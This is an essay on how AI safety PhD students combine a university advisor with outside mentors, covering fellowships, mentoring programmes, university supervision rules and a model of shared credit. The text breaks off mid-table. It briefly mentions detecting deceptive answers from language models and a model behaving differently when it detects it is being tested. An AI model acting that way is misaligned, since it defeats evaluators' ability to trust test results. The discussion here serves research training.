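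I think the deference is more revealing. A student who gets research guidance from a small community of strangers and acquaintances needs that community's approval for feedback, grants and eventually a job, and its members do much of their judging in public. Turner's account fits this, although plenty of students in ordinary labs defer too much to their professors. He finally left his comfortable problems because of a conversation with another student, Quintin Pope, who came to him in early 2022 with a new way of thinking about alignment.

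The arrangement also worked in many ways. Turner said he was bad at writing academic papers when he started. By the time he finished, he had two spotlights, a distinction given to some accepted papers, at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, where he had interned four years earlier.

### Students with other arrangements

Pope was also a PhD student at Oregon State, but he divided his work differently. He enrolled in 2019, drawn by the university's AI research and its record of consistent funding. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he worked with Xiaoli Fern, a computer science professor, on understanding and troubleshooting programs that classify text. They studied how very small changes to a movie review could switch a program's classification from positive to negative, and published the results at a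 2021 conference on language processing.

In his best-known alignment work, an essay that won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy in 2023, Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to become suddenly more capable and abandon human values. Oregon State University mentions no outside mentor, so he appears to have worked on alignment independently while having a normal advisor for his other research. But his research with Fern, though on a different topic, made him less worried about AI.

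Pablo Moreno, whose university had almost nobody who knew about AI safety, suggested on the 2021 panel that students with little chance to work on safety directly should find a supervisor who would teach them something useful for it later, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Moreno also recommended asking a professor's current students how much freedom they really had. Stephen Casper told the same panel that he had written two papers with a collaborator he had never met. Outside guidance can work remotely, but neither panelist described a regular outside mentor.

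The Long-Term Future Fund gave an anonymous Oxford student $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a PhD advised by Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor. Both worked on topics other than AI safety. The student's papers were on causal inference and on government measures against COVID-19, though internships at CHAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed an interest in safety. Gleave, who assessed the grant, wasn't too worried that the student's research was on other topics. He thought students often do well to begin by imitating the people around them, because they get the most detailed feedback on that work. But he also thought that research directions can be "surprisingly sticky", and saw about a 25% chance that the student would not move to more relevant work within three years.

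Amon Elders' interests matched his advisor's more closely. The fund gave him $250,000 for a PhD with Michael Osborne, whose background in Bayesian machine learning suited Elders' interest in how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. Elders was ineligible for most British funding because he wasn't a UK citizen, so the grant helped him secure the place. Osborne was also advising Michael Cohen, a scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Gleave expected the two students to learn from each other. Cohen's position resembled those offered by the institute's scholarships, but Gleave didn't say who guided his research from week to week.

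None of these students described an arrangement that broke down. Turner came closest, because his original advisor disagreed with him about safety, but he left that position before the arrangement could fail.

### Counting the fellows

Complete lists of fellows help show how common split supervision was, which individual stories can't do. Open Philanthropy's 2022 class and the Future of Life Institute's list of PhD fellows include 23 people between them, five of whom are in both.

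The table sorts them by what the funders published about their advisors, with one addition. Open Philanthropy didn't say who advised Gleave, but the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report names Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor closely associated with CHAI, as the advisor.

| Arrangement | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Future of Life Institute, 2022–26 | Each person counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
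| Advisor works on AI safety | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Advisor and student both work on another topic | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advisor works on another topic, and outside researchers guide the safety work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 23 |

The four with safety advisors are Gleave and Cassidy Laidlaw at Berkeley, and Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar at Cambridge. Russell also advised Laidlaw, with Anca Dragan. Langosco and Anwar both worked with David Krueger, who runs a safety lab.

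Daniel Kunin, Maksym Andriushchenko and Qian Huang are the three whose own topic was something else. Kunin used ideas from physics to study how neural networks learn, and one of his two advisors at Stanford was the physicist Surya Ganguli. Andriushchenko, at EPFL in Switzerland, worked on protecting machine learning systems against inputs designed to fool them. Some people would count that as safety research, which would move him up a row. Huang, also at Stanford, wanted machine reasoning to be more like human reasoning, and was working with graph neural networks and large general-purpose models.

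Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin count as unknown. Both described their research in terms of alignment, and both had advisors known for other kinds of machine learning. Chen's advisor was Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich. Jin had four supervisors and used causal inference to make language models more robust and easier to explain. These professors may well have guided the safety work themselves, and nothing in the profiles shows that outsiders did.

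The other unknowns are people whose advisors the funders didn't list. The Future of Life Institute gives each fellow's university and class but nothing about supervision. The students' own websites would probably fill many of these gaps. One of these students, Erik Jenner, had worked with CHAI before starting at Berkeley, so it seems likely that he had a safety advisor.

Finding no fellows with split supervision is only weak evidence that the arrangement was rare. Funders usually describe a student's advisor and research in their profiles, and have no particular reason to mention an outside mentor. If Kunin or Huang had spent every Friday on a safety project with someone at a nonprofit, the profile might look exactly the same. Also, only seven fellows can be classified. If one fellow in five had split supervision, a random sample of seven would include none of them about 21% of the time.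 These seven aren't a random sample either, since all of them come from the 2022 Open Philanthropy class.

Still, there are reasons to expect that split supervision was uncommon among these fellows. The Future of Life Institute told applicants to find a faculty mentor through its directory, *AI Existential Safety Community*, which steered them towards professors who had already expressed an interest in the subject. Funders were also paying to create more safety advisors. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund set aside up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at Krueger's new lab, and a year later two of Open Philanthropy's eleven fellows were his students. Many of Open Philanthropy's earlier fellows, who mostly weren't safety researchers, probably belong in the same category as Kunin and Huang.

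Students without a big fellowship were probably more likely to need outside guidance. In the May 2021 report, Gleave wrote that "many PhD students end up in labs focused on unrelated topics", and that CHAI was the only academic lab with a critical mass of people doing technical safety work. He had told prospective students to care more about a programme's quality than about whether they could work on the topics they thought important. He stood by this, but estimated that graduates of a safety lab would save the six months to a year that others spent catching up on the literature and clarifying their thinking.

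Gleave's remark suggests that most of those students are not on the two lists of fellows, though it doesn't show how many of them found an outside mentor. Turner is on neither list, and neither are students with small grants from other funders, such as Julia Karbing, who received £10,355 in 2024 from the Center on Long-Term Risk for an Oxford doctorate on machine learning and the safety of systems with several AI agents.

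A fair guess is that split supervision was rare among holders of the large fellowships and more common among students who combined funding from several sources.

### Whether later students differ

It is unclear from the Future of Life Institute's later fellows whether the pattern has changed, because their advisors are all among the unknowns. The biographies of some recent students suggest that outside mentoring now often comes before the PhD. Joie Zhang, in the class of 2026, is listed at the University of Washington. As an undergraduate at Princeton, Zhang had two professors as advisors and Lewis Hammond as a mentor through MATS, a months-long programme that pairs junior researchers with safety researchers, according to Zhang's website, *Joie Zhang*. Hammond was one of the PhD students on the 2021 panel.

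Lisa Thiergart, another 2026 fellow, came to her Oxford doctorate with even more experience. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart* names Alex Turner as her mentor there and describes their work on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. She then led a research team at a safety nonprofit. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Lisa Thiergart*, from the university's AI governance initiative, lists her as both a doctoral affiliate and senior director of an AI security task force at an outside institute. Someone in that position may need a supervisor much more for the degree than for research ideas.

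Split supervision is hard to identify from a biography, as two other Oxford cases show. Evžen Wybitul, a doctoral student in engineering science, worked under Google DeepMind researchers in two rounds of MATS, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Evžen Wybitul*, but it isn't clear whether either round took place during the doctorate. According to the university profile *Desiree Cho*, Cho is doing a doctorate on AI safety under Nigel Shadbolt, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, funds the current project. The profile doesn't mention an outside mentor.

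Oxford students also have more options inside the university than they did when the Future of Humanity Institute was recruiting. TSG Lab, which works on technical AI safety and governance, now encourages prospective doctoral students to apply for funded places through an Oxford programme in the same area. A student who gets one can have both a safety advisor and a salary from Oxford, and would have much less reason to copy Turner's arrangement.

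## What outside mentors provide, and how good the feedback is

Turner worked with his outside mentor during a summer at CHAI. Other students have found mentors through short mentoring programmes, in offices that safety researchers share, or by writing a paper with someone at another institution. These routes differ in how much of the mentor's time students get and how long the mentor keeps advising them.

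### Routes to an outside mentor

A research visit works much like an internship. Tomek Korbak did a PhD at the University of Sussex with Chris Buckley and Anil Seth, a neuroscientist best known for work on consciousness. According to a biography in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, Korbak studied how to train AI systems with human feedback and was a visiting researcher at New York University with Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho. This looks a lot like split supervision, though the biography doesn't show how much of the guidance came from Sussex.

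Korbak is also one of 39 mentees listed on the website of Owain Evans, who runs the Berkeley nonprofit Truthful AI. The list goes back to 2016 and includes three current PhD students, one at University College London and two at the University of Toronto. Evans recommends that people who want to join his team apply for the Astra Fellowship, a six-month programme in Berkeley. Experienced safety researchers can write to him or a colleague directly, so a student who already has safety papers doesn't need to go through a programme first.

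Offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI put students near many possible mentors but don't assign them one, so nobody there has agreed to read a student's drafts. The contacts students make are still useful. In a 2024 survey of 72 MATS alumni, one said that joining the London office had led to friendships with people in various organisations and research groups, who passed on information.

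Informal co-authorship can last much longer than a programme. Stephen Casper wrote two papers with a collaborator he had never met, and their work together began without a programme. A respondent in the MATS survey met their mentor through the programme, and the two chose to continue their productive discussions for almost two years.

### What the programmes offer in late 2026

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 and now runs three cohorts a year. Its Autumn 2026 cohort, scheduled for ten weeks, finished on 4 December. The next cohort is longer and has more money for computing. The table compares it with the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

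| | MATS, Winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April | 4 months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Time with mentor | At least an hour a week, plus messages | "Close mentorship", with no set hours | Fellows work closely with mentors, with no set hours |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other support, with no published amount |
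| Enrolled PhD students | May apply; 40 hours a week, or 20 in exceptional cases | May apply; full-time | No separate rule in the announcement |
| Reported results | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security | Over 65% have published work from the fellowship; over 35% joined Anthropic | None yet |

The time commitment is the main difficulty for someone midway through a PhD. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* allows 20 hours a week only for exceptionally strong candidates with other serious responsibilities. People who need a J-1 visa to come to the US can't have this arrangement unless they take part remotely or from the UK. When Anthropic recruited its first fellows for 2025, it was willing to take people with coursework if they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. A student therefore needs a quiet term, a summer or a leave of absence, and usually an advisor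 who doesn't mind.

Work permission rules may also exclude some foreign students. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic required fellows to have permission to work full-time in the US, UK or Canada, and it did not sponsor visas. Student visas often restrict outside work, so being enrolled in a PhD programme in one of these countries wouldn't necessarily be enough.

According to MATS, 28% of the 63 people in its Winter 2023–24 cohort had a PhD or were doing one. Since 10% already had one, about 11 were current PhD students.

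The computing budget is generous by PhD standards. A technical fellow at MATS can spend more on computing in one month than the $10,000 research fund that comes with the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship. But the budget ends with the programme, so a student who plans a thesis around experiments of that size will need other funding.

The programmes also affect the choice of topic. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Most fellows in OpenAI's group at MATS join a project that fits one or two mentors' current research. In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most often shaped a scholar's project, and some assigned the topic or offered a list of topics. A student who used a fellowship to avoid working on a professor's grant could end up working on a mentor's agenda instead, although only for a few months.

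Much of the help in these programmes comes from people other than the mentor. MATS employs research managers, who typically meet fellows every week to ask how the project is going and what is holding it up. They can notice that a student has been stuck for two weeks, which a mentor with an hour to discuss technical results might miss. During a 2023 trial, research managers wrote weekly reports for Ethan Perez, who said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins". In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, the median scholar thought research management had raised their output by 10%.

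The results in the table are hard to interpret, partly because people who pass a selective application process would often have done well elsewhere. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for its Winter 2023–24 research phase, and the companies' programmes have the same problem. Anthropic reported in its earlier posting that over 80% of fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The newer figures could be lower even if the programme didn't get worse, because producing a paper is easier than publishing one, some people turn down offers, and the newest fellows have had little time to publish.

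OpenAI expects each of its fellows to finish a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by February. It will take longer to find out whether anyone uses the work.

### Whether a problem matters and whether the work is sound

A student needs feedback on whether answering the research question would help make AI safer, and on whether the experiment supports the student's conclusion. An outside mentor in AI safety is usually the better judge of the first, but a professor from another part of machine learning may be at least as good a judge of the second.

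Suppose a student trains a detector for deceptive answers from a language model, and it catches 90% of them. A simple keyword filter, the baseline, catches 86%. The detector's performance depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the starting values for training, so the student trains it four more times with different seeds. These versions catch 84%, 93%, 81% and 92%. All five average 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 95%, so the experiment hasn't shown that the detector beats the filter.

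A professor who works on medical images could have asked for the baseline, the repeated runs and the confidence interval without having any opinion about AI safety. But that professor might not know whether the deceptive answers in the test resemble those a dangerous system would give. If they don't, even a detector that clearly beat the filter might have little use.

Some checks on soundness require knowledge of the topic. For example, a language model may have seen the test questions during training, or may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. An advisor who has never worked with language models may not think to check for either, so a student with such an advisor still needs someone who knows the topic to look at the details of the experiment.

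Adam Gleave's advice to PhD students uses roughly this division. He suggests that students keep a list of ideas and write up the best as proposals of one or two pages. They can then ask safety researchers how the work would reduce risk, and AI researchers outside safety whether it is feasible and technically interesting. Early in the PhD, he advises students to focus on getting frequent, detailed feedback on how to carry out a project, perhaps from a junior professor, a postdoc or a senior PhD student. He thinks it's fine at that stage to work on other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety.

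It is less clear how quickly an outside mentor can teach someone which problems matter. MATS asked scholars in its Winter 2023–24 cohort to rate their own improvement on ten-point scales. On average, they reported gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge and 1.53 in technical depth, but 1.35 in research taste and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change (an account of how the research would reduce risk). A student with an off-topic advisor most needs outside help with the last two. The differences are small and people are poor judges of their own taste, but the ratings suggest that a couple of months with a safety mentor only begins to develop these skills.

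The division also appears in general research on supervision. In *Supervisors' competences from doctoral students' perspectives*, Haley, Holmqvist and Johansson reviewed articles published between 1998 and 2019. They treated knowledge of the field and knowledge of research methods as separate competences, along with teaching, relationships and the practical side of supervision. An advisor from another field lacks some knowledge of the student's field but could be excellent at the other four.

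### Research on who teaches PhD students

Studies of PhD students in other fields suggest that the professor is often not the main teacher. *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (Feldon et al., 2019) followed 336 US biology PhD students. The lead professor's activity in the lab and as a mentor didn't significantly predict how the students' research skills developed. But students were more than four times as likely to improve steadily if postdocs and senior PhD students took an active part in lab discussions.

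The study was observational, so something else about those labs may have caused the improvement. If the effect is real, a student with a distant advisor can still get good training from the rest of the lab, provided they spend time there. A student who works most days from a safety office, or leaves for a four-month mentoring programme, could lose contact with the people at the university who were teaching them the most.

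Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, analysed nearly 40,000 scientists and about 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The most successful protégés had worked on original topics and written only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This is encouraging for a student whose topic differs from the professor's, but it doesn't show that a first-year student benefits from an advisor who can't follow the research. The study measured success over whole careers, and the scientists who moved away from their mentors' topics may have been those who could already work independently.

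Students seem to care how available a supervisor is. *Impact of Ph.D. training*, an analysis of a Japanese national survey, cites earlier work by Mainhard and colleagues in which availability was a key factor in how students judged the quality of their supervision. It also cites a survey by Morrison and colleagues in which US social science graduates who got better advice from their dissertation supervisors thought more highly of their programmes. The Japanese analysis notes that such studies have rarely connected students' opinions to their later performance or careers.

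Research on having two supervisors is less informative. *Review of benefits and challenges of co-supervision in doctoral education* (Kálmán, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) defines co-supervision as two supervisors collaborating to guide and support one student's research. It found that the practice was widespread but that little was known about how to do it well. The reasons it lists for the spread of co-supervision include interdisciplinary research and collaboration between universities and other sectors, both of which apply to AI safety.

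Having a nominal advisor and an outside mentor doesn't meet their definition of co-supervision, because only the mentor guides the research and the two may never speak to each other. Students in this arrangement wouldn't get any benefits that come from two experts discussing the same project.

### A good advisor or the right topic

The students on AI Safety Support's 2021 panel mostly favoured a good advisor over a perfect topic match. Casper would take the good advisor if forced to choose, and do safety work on the side by writing a survey paper or posting ideas online. Lewis Hammond advised undergraduates to prioritise good advisors and good projects fairly strongly, because the purpose of their research was mainly to help them get into a competitive degree.

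Rachel Freedman, a PhD student at Berkeley who worked with CHAI, was less willing to separate the two. She recommended looking for a lab with a good advisor, good collaborators and topics relevant to the student's interests. When she applied, she wanted to get into one of a few top US programmes because she knew of people there doing safety-relevant research. By 2021, many more labs without an explicit safety focus accepted such work, and she wasn't sure she would make the same choice again.

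Even a safety lab may leave students to decide much of their research direction. Freedman described CHAI's agenda as a collection of "half-formed PhD student research agendas", since its students were very independent. A student who turned down an excellent advisor elsewhere to join such a lab would gain colleagues who cared about the same questions, but not necessarily a professor who told them what to work on.

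Casper also suggested a way to learn about a safety topic without a mentor. The student picks a subfield, reads and takes notes on 40 or 50 papers, and then produces something from them, such as a survey or a research proposal. Casper had done this a couple of times and would have traded any class he had taken for one of these projects. The method gives a student the background to ask a mentor better questions, but it can't replace someone who will point out that a proposal is a bad idea.

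The panel's advice seems easier to follow now than in 2021, when MATS was about to begin and the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes didn't exist. A student who chooses a good advisor in a neighbouring field can now apply to several programmes for safety guidance, though admission is competitive and most of the help ends after a few months. Neither the panel's advice nor Ngo's extends to nominal advisors.

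### Gleave's argument for PhDs and the replies to it

Gleave wanted more people to become research leads, who come up with research ideas, choose the best ones and decide what to do with the results. In 2024, he argued that a PhD was usually the best training for this role, but not for most roles in AI safety. He thought someone who wanted to excel at running experiments would learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

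The argument depends heavily on quick feedback from an experienced researcher. Gleave thought students should seek it from many people, including postdocs and other professors. A PhD gives students several years in which they are expected to have their own ideas. The professor's reputation also benefits when a student does well, but probably less when supervision is split, because the professor may get little credit for work someone else guided.

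Gleave thought the alternatives usually did worse. Independent researchers tend to work alone, and comments on a document every three months fall far short of his minimum of an hour every other week. Employees at AI companies often work on agendas set by their managers, so they get little practice at choosing problems. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too.

The MATS survey supports part of his warning about junior mentors at nonprofits. Alumni got less from mentors who had very little time or less mentoring experience. The most useful mentors had more time and experience, and they included several safety researchers at large AI companies. But 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Students and junior researchers can evidently teach each other a lot, as the work of Feldon and colleagues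 suggests.

One commenter thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad habits. The commenter said that students learn poor methods, learn to write to sound clever, become possessive about ideas, and sometimes have an incentive to commit fraud. In the commenter's view, almost any other job would be better preparation for someone whose only option was an advisor who didn't do clear, honest research.

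Gleave agreed that such labs existed and that students should avoid them by reading a professor's work closely and asking current students hard questions, but he didn't agree that almost any other job would be better. He thought a PhD would drill into students the basic habits of sound experiments, which he often found missing from work by people in AI safety who had neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored by an experienced researcher. He had also seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become fine researchers, though he admitted that PhD programmes might have selected people who would have done well anyway.

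*Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* reports two randomised trials relevant to the argument about habits. In each, 302 PhD students completed the trial, choosing what to do in invented situations. Hearing about a postdoc's experience made almost no difference to how often they chose a questionable practice (43.2%, compared with 45.4% in the control group). When the supervisor in the story didn't object to the practice, 40% chose it, compared with 29% of the control group.

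The second difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.94 to 2.05. The trials don't establish that a permissive supervisor makes students more likely to choose questionable practices, but they don't rule out a large effect either. The control groups may be more worrying for split supervision, because many students in them chose a questionable practice without any encouragement. Somebody needs to be close enough to the work to object, and an outside mentor who sees only a few finished graphs each week could easily miss the problem.

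Other commenters argued about whether there is enough time for a PhD. Gleave estimated that becoming a research lead takes around five years, which looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world on an enormous scale) within five years. If it were ten years away, he wrote, about five years would be left to use the training. One commenter objected that "within ten years" could mean next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD might be worthwhile if it made someone's later research three times as good.

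Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten years, and that only research done before then counts. Someone who starts safety research now gets five useful years on average. Someone who first spends five years on an unrelated PhD averages 1.25 useful years afterwards. Even if that research is three times as good, it is worth only 3.75 ordinary years. But if the student also does safety research of ordinary quality throughout the PhD, that adds another 3.75, for a total of 7.5 ordinary years.

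The threefold improvement is only the commenter's example, and a different forecast would change the result. Still, the calculation shows why it matters whether a student can work on safety during the PhD. Another commenter similarly argued that students lose far less time to a PhD if they spend it on safety research, as Casper did. An outside mentor can make that possible in a department where nobody else works on safety.

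### How much feedback a student gets

The table quantifies Gleave's comparison of slow experiments with fast advice, assuming a five-year PhD with 50 working weeks a year.

| Source of feedback | Number of occasions |
|---|---|
| A project outcome every six months for five years | 10 |
| A meeting every other week for five years | About 125 |
| A weekly meeting for five years | About 250 |
| A weekly meeting during one six-month programme | About 26 |
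| A weekly meeting during one 12-week programme | 12 |

A six-month programme therefore gives a student more than twice as many chances to hear an expert's opinion as an entire PhD gives them to see a project succeed or fail. But it provides only about a tenth as many as weekly meetings with a good advisor would, and a fifth as many as Gleave's minimum.

Comparing hours gives a similar result. Scholars in the Winter 2023–24 cohort reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of three. At the median rate, a 12-week programme provides 24 hours with a mentor. The minimum of an hour every other week comes to 125 hours over five years. A student whose advisor gave them no time would need about five such programmes to reach that total, or a mentor who kept meeting them after the first programme ended.

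The number of meetings also overstates how much a programme helps fellows learn to choose problems. Gleave imagined a student bringing a new idea every week and hearing whether it was promising. According to MATS, most of its fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks and spend the rest of the programme refining and carrying it out. Over twelve meetings, a fellow might therefore hear opinions on three or four ideas and discuss one of them at length. A student with a weekly meeting at university has the same problem, but can choose several projects over five years.

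A mentor's opinion is also weaker evidence than a result. Mentors can be wrong about what will work, and 26 meetings with the same mentor repeat the same blind spots. A finished project shows whether the method worked in that experiment, but may not show whether the project was worth doing. Turner's work on impact measures succeeded by ordinary academic standards, but he later decided he should have stopped much earlier. Many more meetings with people who liked the topic might not have changed his mind sooner.

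### When the advisor and the mentor disagree

An advisor and a mentor can disagree without either being wrong. In the detector example, the mentor might want the student to drop the project because the deceptive answers are unrealistic, which is probably the right decision for safety research. The advisor might want the student to finish it because a careful negative result would make a good thesis chapter, and that is probably better for completing the degree.

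Gleave expected students to get conflicting advice and thought that learning whom to listen to, and when, was part of their job. He thought a student whose judgement differed from their advisor's was on the way to becoming a research lead. That's reasonable advice for a fourth-year student, but a first-year may have no basis for choosing between two experts and could easily follow whichever one they spoke to last.

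When the advisor and mentor disagree, an advisor with more experience of experiments should usually get the benefit of the doubt on baselines and statistics, even if the mentor knows more about AI safety. The mentor's opinion should normally count for more on whether the problem matters. The student can also talk to both of them together, which was easier for Turner than for most, or at least show each what the other wrote.

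The advisor and the mentor also both have some power over the student. The advisor assesses progress towards the degree. At MATS, a fellow needs the mentor's endorsement to continue into the extension, and a mentor's opinion may matter for a job. So a student may have good reasons to please each of them, regardless of who is right.

Disagreements about how a student spends their time can be harder than disagreements about research. One respondent to the alumni survey said the programme had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor because they "left for a bit to do stuff completely unrelated to my phd". A professor who is happy for a student to have an outside mentor may still object to several months without progress on the thesis. The student would do better to agree with the professor beforehand on whether the project can become a thesis chapter.

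### What happens when the programme ends

The MATS survey included several PhD students. After the programme, one returned to Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another planned to pause the PhD indefinitely to join Anthropic.

MATS fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months. More than 80% of those who apply get one, with continued mentoring, computing support and $7,680 a month to live on. In January 2026, MATS estimated that fellows spent about 60% of their total time in the extension.

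In the 2024 MATS extension, scholars met their mentors less often than in the main programme, and MATS expected them to become more independent. According to MATS, 75% of the 36 participants published their results as a paper, an online post or a codebase. Less frequent mentoring may be adequate for a PhD student who also meets with a university advisor, but a student with a nominal advisor gets less of their only regular guidance.

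Fellows can usually continue their projects at university, though with much less money for computing. Anthropic's fellows mainly use models and tools that are also available outside the company, and OpenAI gives its fellows no access to its internal systems. A mentor who remains a co-author may still need their employer's approval before publishing.

The most natural way to keep a company mentor is to take a job on the mentor's team, which is common according to Anthropic's figures. But it may mean leaving the PhD early, and a Future of Life Institute fellow who takes such a job would be bound by the pledge to give away half their pay.

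Mentors also change jobs. Since finishing a PhD at Sussex, Korbak has worked at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI. A student whose mentor changes jobs that often could lose access to computing resources, or the new employer might not want the mentor to spend time on the project. Even mentors who stay in one job have limited time for students. When MATS surveyed its Winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that time spent on another scholar would be taken from their own projects.

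Professors change jobs too. David Krueger, who advised two of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows at Cambridge, has since moved to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. When a university advisor leaves, the student is still enrolled, and the university has rules about who must supervise them. An outside mentor has no formal duties to the student, so when one leaves, the student may have to find another on their own.

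## Who is responsible for the student

A university takes on written duties towards the PhD students it admits. Funders of safety fellowships take on fewer, and informal outside mentors take on none.

### What a university promises

The University of Oxford's rules are unusually detailed, and several AI safety students with outside funding have studied there. *Section 4* of its research degree policy, which covers supervision, keeps the student's department responsible for them as long as they are on the university's register. The department appoints the supervisor, reviews their performance and can replace them. The supervisor must meet a new student by the second week of term, return written work within a reasonable time, and give early advice on experimental design, data storage and research ethics.

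Oxford doesn't fix the number of meetings, but its Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences (MPLS) Division, which includes computer science, says students should typically expect at least one every two weeks, averaged over the year. This is in line with Gleave's minimum. The division also treats six full-time students as the normal maximum for one supervisor.

Every quarter, the student and supervisor both contribute to a report, which has to describe their recent contact or explain why there was none. Either of them can flag a concern about academic progress as minor, major or severe. A severe flag should lead to a prompt meeting with the director of graduate studies, the academic who oversees the department's research students. A student who has a problem with the supervisor personally is supposed to go to the director separately.

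Some of these rules fit badly with split supervision. In the MPLS Division, one "responsible supervisor" signs the forms and is accountable for the student's academic progress and welfare, and this person should be doing research in the relevant discipline. Departments shouldn't admit a candidate if the university has no suitable specialist to supervise them. A strict reading of these rules would exclude a safety student whose only expert guidance comes from a nonprofit. But a department can reasonably say that the discipline is machine learning, so a professor who works on computer vision qualifies.

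### Whether an outsider can have a formal role

An outside mentor can sometimes become an official supervisor. The MPLS Division lets someone from a company or other external organisation supervise alongside the responsible supervisor if they have a relevant doctorate, expertise in the student's subject and at least three years' experience in research and development. Some experienced mentors at AI companies would easily meet this standard, but a talented 25-year-old without a PhD at a safety nonprofit would not.

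The University of Oxford's *Code of Practice on Supervision of Graduate Students* similarly allows humanities departments, including philosophy, to appoint an external supervisor in appropriate cases, such as when a multidisciplinary project needs expertise that Oxford has only in part. If the supervisor isn't on the permanent academic staff, the director of graduate studies must check at least once a term that the arrangement is working for both sides.

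In the US, an outside mentor's most likely formal role is a seat on the thesis committee, and the rules vary even within the University of California. UC San Diego requires at least four committee members to hold UC San Diego faculty appointments. UC Santa Barbara's *Committee Nomination Workflow on Gradpoint* describes a committee of three faculty members, with a tenure-track professor from the student's department as chair or co-chair. Departments there must ask the Graduate Council for an exception.

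UC Riverside's *Non-Senate Participation on Oral Qualifying Exam, Dissertation and Thesis Committees* (2022) requires a nominee from business or industry to have a CV, a written justification, and education and experience comparable to a professor's. It also requires that no professor on the campus have the same knowledge. A safety researcher would probably meet this last requirement at a university where nobody worked on AI safety, but could fail it at one that had just hired a safety professor.

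The University of Oregon allows outside experts on dissertation committees only by petition. Its *Dissertation Committee Policy*, in force since July 2026, also requires an institutional representative, who evaluates the work impartially and makes sure the committee follows the rules. This person often knows something about the topic but isn't required to.

Giving the outside mentor a seat on the student's committee is a poor substitute for supervision, because the committee may meet only a few times during the degree. But the mentor does meet the professors that way, and so knows whom to call if worried about the student.

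### What a funder can find out

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires a report of about one page each summer, written by the student, who wants the funding to continue. A report that short can show that the student is still enrolled, has published something and has a plan for next year, but not whether anyone has looked at the student's code or whether the student and professor have met in recent months. If a project stalls in August, FLI may not hear about it for almost a year.

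At Oxford, two people each report on the student's progress four times a year, or up to 32 reports over a four-year doctorate. If either of them reports honestly, the department should learn of a stalled project within about three months.

Funders can get this information too. Under the 2019–20 terms in the University of Oxford's *Boise Trust Studentship*, the trust's board receives the termly reports from the student, the supervisor and the director of graduate studies. This creates almost no extra work for the trust, because the university collects the reports anyway. A safety funder could ask for the same, though students may write less frankly if they know the reader controls their stipend.

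| | Written duty to the student | Regular information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| University department | Provide a supervisor, and cover when the supervisor is away | Quarterly reports, at Oxford | Can change the supervisor |
| University advisor | Meetings, feedback and progress reports | Whatever the student shows them | Signs or refuses progress forms |
| Safety funder | Pay the award while the student remains eligible | Often one short report a year | Can stop the money |
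| Informal outside mentor | None | Often the closest view of the research | Can give or withdraw time |

Many mentors care a great deal about their students, and a good one may notice a problem long before anybody at the university does. But a mentor whose student has missed three calls in a row has no formal way to report it, and may not know the name of the student's university advisor.

### A small model of shared credit

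People can also neglect a student because they get too little out of helping. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed free riding, in which members of a team leave the work to each other. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, describes several people who each choose how hard to work. They can see the team's total output but not each other's effort, and each cares only about their own pay and effort. If they divide the output among themselves, someone who works harder puts in all the extra effort but receives only part of the gain, so everyone does less than would be best for the team.

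Supervision resembles this if the output is the student's research and the pay is credit, such as authorship and reputation. Suppose that each unit of a supervisor's effort, *e*, adds *a* to the value of the research, and that the supervisor receives a share *s* of the credit. Effort costs the supervisor *e*²/2, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The supervisor then chooses *e* to make this as large as possible:

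*s* × *a* × *e* − *e*²/2

The supervisor gains *s* × *a* in credit from one more unit of effort and gives up *e* to provide it, so they stop at *e* = *s* × *a*. This adds *a* × *e*, or *s* × *a*², to the research. Productivity is squared because a more capable supervisor achieves more per hour and also has more reason to work longer.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The student keeps whatever credit is left.

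| Arrangement | Advisor | Outside mentor | Added to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic advisor alone | *a* = 10, *s* = 0.6 | None | 60 |
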